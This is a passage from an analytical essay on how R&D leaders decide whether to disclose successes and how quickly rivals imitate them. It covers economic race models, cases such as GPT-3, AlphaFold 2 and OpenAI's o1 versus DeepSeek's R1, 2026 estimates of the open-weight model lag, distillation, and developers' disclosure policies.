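Imitation costs also leave out much of what the imitator spent earlier on research that wasn't aimed at the copy. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that this earlier research largely determines whether a firm can use outside knowledge. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They draw on studies of how individuals learn, including one in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did.

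On this view, research produces new knowledge and also prepares a firm to understand other people's. That may be why managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's technology. One manager told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own research in other areas. Bell Labs could copy the ruby laser in 25 days partly because it had already studied ruby for years, and nobody would have counted that work as a cost of imitation.

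Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy this capacity by hiring people or acquiring another company. New technical staff take time to become useful because they have to learn the firm's needs and routines. The Vienna porcelain factory seems to have succeeded by hiring workmen from Meissen, but it was new, had few routines of its own, and wanted to repeat a process the workmen already knew. A firm that needs to fit a new technology into an existing business has a harder task.

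A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". The firm no longer understands the field well enough to notice important advances, so it sees no reason to invest. If it does notice one, it has to rebuild its knowledge from a lower base, at a higher cost. A spectacular demonstration can make an advance obvious even to people without expertise, as the bombing of Hiroshima did, but it doesn't reduce the cost of rebuilding that knowledge.

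The managers thought few competitors could duplicate a major new product. Levin and colleagues report that in 100 of 129 industries, the median estimate was five or fewer firms. For a typical new product, the most common answer was six to ten. But the survey left out companies that were not publicly traded, and managers at established firms may have overlooked start-ups that could also have copied the products.

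## When does a leader gain by hiding its success?

When only a handful of firms could copy a new product, the leader can consider how each would react to news of its success. A rival would learn that the technology works, but also that another firm got it working first, which may leave less to win.

The search model can show both effects. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a technology is feasible, would succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year if it is, and expects a prize of 10. Its expected return is 1.4 a year, against a cost of 1. A leader then announces a success that cuts the prize for coming second to 4. The firm now knows the technology is feasible, but it quits because its expected return has fallen to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 a year. A rival that slows down or quits because the leader's success has made second place worth less is showing the discouragement effect.

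| Rival's belief before the news | Prize for second place | If the leader stays silent | If the leader announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | Never starts | Starts, and works until it succeeds |
| 0.7 | 8 | Quits after 4.2 years without success | Works until it succeeds |
| 0.3 | 4 | Never starts | Never starts |
| 0.7 | 4 | Quits after 4.2 years without success | Quits at once |

A leader that wants no competition should therefore keep quiet if second place is still worth 8. If it is worth only 4, the leader should announce its success to any rival that is already working. That rival had a 57% chance of succeeding before it gave up, and the announcement lowers that chance. The table assumes that a rival that has heard nothing still expects a prize of 10 and doesn't suspect that anyone has won.

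### When rivals can see each other's progress

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race in which firms don't know how hard the research is. When one firm succeeds at an intermediate stage, its rival is behind and therefore less likely to win. But the rival may also conclude that the project is easier than it feared, or in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger. Choi noted that earlier models had left out the encouraging effect, and suggested that it might explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation.

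How large a prize would keep the trailing firm in such a race? Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, give an answer for two competitors and two stages, where only the first stage may be impossible. Once the leader has finished that stage, the trailing firm continues only if the final prize is at least

(c/μ) × [1 + (2μ + d)/λ]

Here c is the yearly cost of work, λ and μ are the success rates for the first and second stages, and d is the discount rate. With a cost of 1, both rates at 0.2 and no discounting, the trailing firm needs a prize of at least 15 to keep working, while the leader needs only 5. The trailing firm needs more because it has to finish the first stage before the leader finishes the second, and would then have only an even chance of winning. For any prize between 5 and 15, the trailing firm quits even though it has learned that the first stage is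 feasible.

Bimpikis and colleagues mainly studied what a contest's sponsor should tell the contestants. If a public leaderboard shows no progress, contestants get discouraged sooner because they take the lack of progress as a bad sign. The paper compares a contest with a leaderboard to one in which the sponsor reveals nothing during the contest. Both have the same expected budget, and the leaderboard contest's final prize is large enough to keep a trailing contestant in. Under these conditions, someone is more likely to finish without a leaderboard, but contests that are finished take less time with one.

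In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, firms can adjust how much they spend on research, not just whether to continue. As they grow more pessimistic, they spend less and may leave. At any given level of belief, firms tend to spend more when they have more competitors. But the number of competitors also affects how quickly beliefs change, so firms with more competitors don't always spend more. Like Choi's model, this one assumes that firms see the results of each other's research.

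The discouragement effect may also be weaker than the search model implies, because in that model past work doesn't improve a firm's chance of success. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) let firms build up knowledge over time and found that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

### When a firm can keep a success secret

In Song and Zhao's model, two rival firms each decide whether to reveal a success to the other. Both start on a first stage that may be impossible, such as developing a new engine for a fighter jet. Each firm pays for every year it spends on this stage and can quit for good without the other noticing. The second stage, such as building the jet, is certain to be feasible and adds no cost.

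A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and collect a reward for it, which lets both firms work on the second stage. Or it can say nothing and work on the second stage alone, but it then risks splitting the first reward if its rival has also found the solution. Whoever finishes the second stage first takes the second reward.

Song and Zhao prove that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, a strategy that is each firm's best reply when the other uses it too. In this equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success, hides a later one, and quits if it has found nothing by a certain date. Early on, the rival will keep working for a long time and may well find the solution, so it is safer to disclose and claim the reward. Later, the rival is close to giving up, and disclosure would keep it from quitting.

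In one of their examples, the firms think the first stage has an 80% chance of being feasible, in which case each would need a year on average to solve it. Work costs 0.8 a year, and the rewards are 1 and 0.2. A firm discloses a success that comes in the first 5 weeks, hides one that comes in the next 10, and quits after about 15 weeks. If work costs only 0.2 a year, it discloses for the first 70 weeks, hides for the next 10, and then quits. These dates imply that a feasible first stage leads to a disclosure about 19% of the time when work costs 0.8 a year and 93% of the time when it costs 0.2. A rival benefits from a success only if it comes early, whereas in Choi's model the rival always learns of a success because no firm can hide one.

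Because firms can hide a success, each also worries that the other has already succeeded, and this can discourage them even when neither has. In the expensive example, the two firms put in about 31 weeks of fruitless work between them before both quit, while a single firm with no competitor would have put in 36.

The result depends on the first reward being large compared with the second. Otherwise, no firm would disclose anything. Song and Zhao contrast this with another model, in which a solution becomes more valuable the longer its owner waits. Firms in that model hide early successes and disclose mature ones. In Song and Zhao's own model, a firm that discloses gives its rivals the whole solution, which is far more than an existence proof.

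### Reasons to announce anyway

A company can announce that it has a new technology without explaining how it works. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) studies firms that do this by issuing a press release about a pending patent application, whose contents normally stay confidential for 18 months. The announcement makes a follower more optimistic about its own research, but also more worried about infringing the leader's patent. If the two firms' projects have little in common, this worry can outweigh the optimism and keep the follower out. If the projects are very similar, the follower may become optimistic enough to start, so the leader does better to keep quiet.

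Angenendt and Ganglmair checked this against press releases by American firms. As they predicted, announcements were more common where competitors' research was less alike. But they inferred how alike the research was from how similar the firms' products were, and their data don't show whether followers dropped projects after a leader's announcement.

Disclosing some details can also deter a rival, by showing that the leader is committed. In the model in Gill (2004), *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a follower can use part of whatever the leader discloses. When competition is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader discloses promising results in the hope that the follower will quit, but may hide very good ones because they would help the follower more. For example, if the follower's own result is worth 0.3 and it can close half the gap with the leader,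 it gains 0.1 from a leader's result worth 0.5, but 0.3 from one worth 0.9. Gill suggests that Boeing may have been trying to deter competitors in January 2003, when it said that naming its planned 7E7 airliner, which was not due to enter service until 2008, showed its commitment to building it.

When a government reveals its lead to discourage a rival, the attempt can fail badly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped the United States would accept being behind, but it sped up instead, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. A company often has less to gain from developing a technology once a competitor has succeeded, but a government may want a weapon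 more once its enemy has one, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

South Africa hid its nuclear weapons. It assembled the first in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the secrecy, although few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, writes that armed forces may conceal a system to delay an adversary's response or reveal one to influence what competitors do.

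A leader may also need money or staff, and a success can't attract investors or engineers who haven't heard of it. Customers need convincing too, as the Wright brothers found.

Another reason to publish a result is to establish priority, which can make it harder for anyone else to patent the same thing, because a patent has to cover something new. Gill cites a calculation that one in six of the patents IBM received between 1996 and 2001 referred to IBM's own technical bulletin. But Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that firms become more secretive about breakthroughs along the way when the reward for winning the whole race is very large. Strong legal protection for prior use has the same effect, since it lets a secret inventor keep using an invention that somebody else later patents.

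### AI races and shared disasters

Models of AI races add a shared danger. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which also covers weapons such as engineered pathogens, two states with different capabilities each choose how much performance to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win, but if the winner has neglected safety, its technology may cause a disaster that harms both.

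The risk of disaster is easiest to calculate when even a tiny lead in performance decides the race. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 0.1. If both states know that the leader is ahead by at least 0.9 on the model's scale of capability, the leader doesn't need to take any risks. If the gap is 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50%, and if it is 0.09, the chance is 90%. A leader can therefore lower the risk by revealing a large lead, but revealing a narrow one can raise it.

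On average across all possible gaps between the two states, the race is more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if small leads matter a great deal. When luck plays a larger part, openness is safer. The model doesn't let states choose what to reveal, so it can't predict whether a leader would hide its success.

Rivals may want to slow down together, in which case secrecy can hurt the leader too. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can agree to develop AI no faster than safety research advances. Going faster risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a lag, when the rival deploys them. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out, and a longer lag allows a larger lead.

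In an invented example, a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year, and its rival's lowers them at 30%. Safety research advances at half of full speed, firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and going beyond what is safe brings disaster at a rate of 8% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, keeping the agreement is then worth 10 years of current profits, counted from the day the next models go on sale. Breaking it is worth 7.7 years of profits if the rival notices at once, 8.9 if it notices after a year, and slightly more than 10 if it notices after two. The agreement can therefore last only if the rival would notice a breach within just under two years.

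If the risk of disaster is low enough, no such agreement lasts, however short the lag, and if it is high enough, an agreement can survive any lag. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. The model assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. That assumption fails when a developer uses an unreleased system internally to speed up its own research, which can give it a larger lead than the model allows.

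Faster detection is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot resume development once they stop. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs. But if a firm only partly trusts its rival, faster detection can mean it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, so an agreement to stop immediately can fail.

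None of these models measures how much time a rival saves by learning of a success. They use assumed success rates, prizes and risks to work out what rational players would do, so the results show whether an announcement could speed up or slow down a rival, but not the size of the effect on real ones. They also mostly leave out theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Theft of algorithms or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, was among the most common events, and players often deceived each other about agreements to slow down. Theft has also happened in real races, as when Stalin's spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb.

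## How quickly have rivals matched new AI capabilities?

AI developers often announce what a new system can do while keeping part of the method secret. In three well-documented cases between 2020 and 2025, rivals took from four months to almost two years to match or nearly match the result. The time they took depended heavily on what they already had.

### GPT-3, 2020

OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper described the model's design, size and training data, but OpenAI did not release the model or its training software. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, tracked what rivals did next. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a better model called Gopher after seven months, but did not publish it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, appeared after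 23 months.

Meta's project lasted 78 days, so most of those 23 months passed before the work began. Cottier estimates that the computing for OPT-175B cost about $6 million in total, against $49 million for GPT-3. That is an imitation cost ratio of about 0.12, far below Mansfield's average of 0.65 for ordinary products. But Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, which would have made the model cheaper even if OpenAI had not built one first.

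The main obstacle for most would-be imitators was a lack of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to copy GPT-3 on donated computers but only managed a model about a ninth of the size. DeepMind and Google already had the machines, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks they had not realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improved as they got larger.

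Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, made a rare numerical estimate of the time saved. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that the Gopher team had begun scaling up before GPT-3 but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Another researcher thought GPT-3 had advanced other laboratories' work by about a year.

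A bare existence proof can't account for all of the six months. Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the published paper and the excitement that followed. That excitement grew mainly after people began posting examples of what GPT-3 could write. The paper also showed rivals that they should build the same kind of model but much bigger.

### AlphaFold 2, 2020

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It competed in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have not yet published. On 30 November 2020 the organisers announced that many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind outlined the method in a conference talk the next day but did not publish the full details and code until 15 July 2021.

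By then a team led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, and posted a paper on it in June, six and a half months after the talk. In it, they list what they took from DeepMind's presentation. For example, DeepMind's network worked directly on the sequences of related proteins instead of on statistics computed from them. It also passed information back and forth between those sequences and a map of the distances between parts of the protein. The Washington team tried several designs based on such ideas and got the best results by adding a third channel for the coordinates in space.

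So the team learned a lot from a short talk about which direction to take, but had to work out the design itself. Baker's group started from a strong position, having come second in the contest with its own neural network. RoseTTAFold was also less accurate than AlphaFold 2, so six and a half months is how long the team took to nearly match it.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts them as the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, in which it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. OpenAI said it trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, which lets a model make many attempts and reinforces the successful ones.

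Two graphs in the launch post showed that o1's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think on each question. OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples but showed users of the product only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. According to *OpenAI o1*, a summary of the release, the company did not disclose how it rewarded the model, what data it used, how large the model was or any recipe that others could follow. Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked and a good deal about which direction to pursue, but very little about how to build such a model.

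The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek also published its method and let anyone download the model. *On DeepSeek’s r1* quotes the R1 paper's claim that the model performed comparably to the December 2024 version of o1. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

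The most informative part of DeepSeek's paper concerns an experimental version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and a program checked which were right. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

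Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question. The 4 right answers get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training, close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Its chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for length. They were hard to read and sometimes switched languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds.

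### Why was DeepSeek so quick?

DeepSeek had invented that training method before o1 existed. *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, described the method and reported that it raised a small model's score on competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. But when the researchers allowed the model many attempts at each problem, it solved no more problems than it had before the training. They concluded that the training had made the model more reliable but not fundamentally more capable. In May, the company reported a more hopeful sign in a larger model, whose skill in mathematics and coding kept improving over longer training.

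So DeepSeek already had a suitable method, but its own evidence was mixed on whether using much more of it would be worthwhile. OpenAI's graphs were direct evidence on that question. An announcement that a model could now solve contest problems would have been less useful on its own, because DeepSeek would not have known whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a bigger model or better data.

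OpenAI's hint still left DeepSeek with a lot to work out. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately and having the model search through a tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both of these methods, but DeepSeek reported that neither worked well. Finding the right method took much longer than using it. DeepSeek later reported that the main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 198 and 80 hours, less than twelve days together. It also needed a strong model to start from, and used DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024 as part of a line of models it was developing anyway.

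The timing of other releases suggests that the announcement mattered. Alibaba and Google released reasoning models in November and December 2024, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published one on the same day as R1. These models all appeared in the four months after o1, whereas nobody had released a comparable one in the year before it. The companies could have reached the same point because their underlying models had all improved, but then at least one might have been expected to get there before OpenAI. Rumours about OpenAI's reasoning research had also circulated since late 2023, so some companies may have started work before the announcement.

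Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, congratulated DeepSeek in January 2025 on having "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. That seems fair for the training method, but less so for the decision to invest heavily in it. DeepSeek's independent progress explains how it could match o1 in months, but it most likely did so that winter because it knew from o1 which direction to pursue. Since DeepSeek was already heading the same way, o1 probably saved it months rather than years.

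In 2026 OpenAI staff and others were still arguing over whether the o1 launch post had given too much away. Its two graphs probably did OpenAI the most harm, because they showed rivals where to spend their computing power. Hiding o1's chains of thought protected OpenAI for only about four months. In February 2025, after DeepSeek had let users read R1's reasoning in full, OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of its own models' reasoning.

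Imitation became faster still once DeepSeek published its training method. Within days, graduate students at Berkeley used the same approach to teach a small model to reason through a number game, for about $30 of computing. Their task was far easier than matching o1, but they also already knew which kind of reward worked.

### How far behind are the followers in 2026?

Evaluators now estimate such gaps regularly. Most compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so this comparison overlaps with one between China and the United States.

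Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran its own tests for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Two independent analysts made estimates from published scores, yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Both used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and scaling01 also used Epoch's. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports estimates for hacking skills from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Barry gives others in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

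| Source | Follower | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, Epoch index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
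| Semafor, hacking only | Open-weight models | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, hacking only | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

All of these measure how long ago the leaders had the follower's present score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore between five and eight and a half months behind, depending on whether one counts from Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.

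Epoch AI gets a shorter average because it uses a lenient test for when an open-weight model has matched a closed one. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the two models as level if the open-weight one comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four. Six months fits the size of the gap, which was 8 points, or roughly seven months' progress at the rate the leaders had been gaining, about 14 points a year.

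CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − δ))]

It then fits a trend line to the best models from each country and measures the gap in time between the lines. On its capability scale, every 200 additional points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

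Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave 2.7% in April, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quoted Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October, also as a record low. The 6% figure could be a record low after April's 2.7% because the two come from different tests. Converting either figure to months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests were rising.

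The lag also varies with the skill. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The same month, British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Lambert objects to expressing the gap as a single number because it varies by skill.

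Closed developers also trail one another. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the closest Google had been to the lead since February (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, eight points above Google's model (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On another index, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is about as long as many of the lags in the table, so Chinese and open-weight developers are not the only ones a few months behind.

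### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, whereas on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one public set of mathematics problems, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

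Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. Outsiders can measure the lag only from the date the leader makes its success public. For example, Anthropic's staff may have been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Followers can hold models back too, but scaling01 suspects that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add another month to the true lag.

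A backward-looking lag is also a poor guide to how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If both improve at the same steady rate, the two times are equal, but if the leader has sped up, the follower needs longer. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch's index, but projected from the trend in Chinese models that they would take eleven months to match Mythos Preview. A single skill can spread sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published with Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that models with hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived about five months after it.

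A good test score also doesn't guarantee a useful product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding that earns Anthropic its money. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but by the paper's account, the 130 days measure how long DeepSeek took to match o1's test results, and a commercially equivalent model took longer.

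### Research, people and chips

As with the telescope, a short lag doesn't show that a demonstration saved rivals time, because everyone may be benefiting from the same research and cheaper chips.

Published research helped. After GPT-3, the chipmaker Nvidia released software for training very large models, and Meta, EleutherAI and several others built on it. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which each follower publishes a tool or a result that lets the next one catch up with less skill or money. Followers can therefore learn from one another even when the leader keeps its own methods secret. DeepSeek's paper on R1 similarly helped others build reasoning models.

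Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and they took their knowledge with them. They already knew that large language models worked, so Anthropic's progress isn't evidence that existence proofs speed up imitators. Staff moves are a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's R1, since the company had recruited mostly within China and had published its training method before OpenAI's o1 came out.

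Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the leaders on most measures despite having much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Falling costs partly explain how Chinese developers have kept up, because a follower that repeats a result later can use better chips and methods, as Meta did. A follower that knows which approaches work can also avoid using computing power on experiments that failed for the leader.

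### Distillation

American officials favour another explanation, distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared this method with training a smaller model directly by reinforcement learning. The directly trained model scored 47.0% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, while the same starting model trained on examples produced with R1 scored 72.6%.

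Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a rival can't begin with only an announcement. Once the leader sells access, a rival can copy some of the leader's design work without learning how the model was made. A short lag would then be evidence of how much rivals can copy from a product, but very weak evidence of how much it helps them to know that the product can be built.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers may have improved the model that R1 started from, but they are a poor explanation for R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 71.0%, because during that rise the model learned from its own attempts and a program that checked them. OpenAI had also hidden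 o1's chains of thought, so a rival could not simply collect them through the product.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

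The public evidence doesn't show how large a factor distillation is. According to scaling01, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, which could mark the start of large-scale distillation. But scaling01 also lists other explanations, including the possibility that catching up is easier when the leaders have shown the way. The weaker results on private tests don't show this either, because a model might do worse on them whether its developer had distilled a rival's answers or only practised on the public tests.

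Cutting off distillation would be a better test. Once American companies manage to block it, the lag should grow if distillation is the main way rivals catch up, but not if they learn mostly from announcements and published papers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind. But he attributes this to both export controls on chips and the crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag would not show which was responsible.

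## Can an AI developer hide what is possible while selling or announcing it?

A developer that blocks distillation stops rivals from training on its model's answers, but they can still see what the model does. To hide that, the developer has to stop selling the model, stop talking about it, or both. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Example | What rivals learn about feasibility | What rivals learn about method |
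|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model | OpenAI's o1 | What it can do, which anyone can test | Clues from its behaviour, and answers to train on |
| Announce results without release | OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture | The announced result, if outsiders can check it | What the developer chooses to describe |
| Use it only internally | Anthropic's "Model 2" | What the developer reports, if anything | Almost nothing, unless staff leave or talk |
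| Keep its existence secret | DeepMind's Gopher, for about a year | Nothing, unless it leaks | Nothing, unless it leaks |

A developer can apply two of these policies to the same model. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 is open to the public and Mythos 5 only to invited partners. Fable 5 has more filters, and Anthropic says that when they detect a request about hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead. Customers can therefore test most of the model's abilities, but they have to rely on Anthropic's published scores for its hacking ability.

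### Which channels reveal feasibility, and which reveal method

Rivals can learn more about a product's method from using it than its seller intends. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but rivals could still see how long it thought and how much that helped. A model's answers are also useful as training data. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy really improves at a high-risk skill such as coding, hacking or biology. One business customer could collect that many transcripts in ordinary use, so volume alone is a poor way to spot an attacker.

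Results from an unreleased model are strong evidence of feasibility when outsiders can check them. Mathematicians could verify OpenAI's disproof without using the model that found it. The disproof shows how to solve the problem but not how to train a model that can. Developers often also reveal some of their method, as OpenAI did when it described how its agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

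Large purchases of computing power reveal less. A rival that hears of a chip order learns that the buyer expects a bigger model to be worth the money, but the buyer may be wrong. Like the missing physics papers that Flerov noticed, the order is evidence only of an attempt. A company selling shares has to describe its business and its risks to investors, and it has good reason to advertise what its models can do, but it can usually leave out how it trains them.

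Staff who change employers take methods with them, including the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. They are probably the most damaging source of leaks for a leading developer that wants to protect its design, as Meissen found when Vienna hired its workmen. Rumours mostly convey that something is possible, and they do so unreliably. A rumour that reached OpenAI in September 2026 named the wrong problems but still prompted a successful search.

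The information that developers must disclose by law goes mainly to officials. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law exempts them from public records requests, so a rival can't get them that way. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. It may cut trade secrets from the report if it describes and justifies the cuts.

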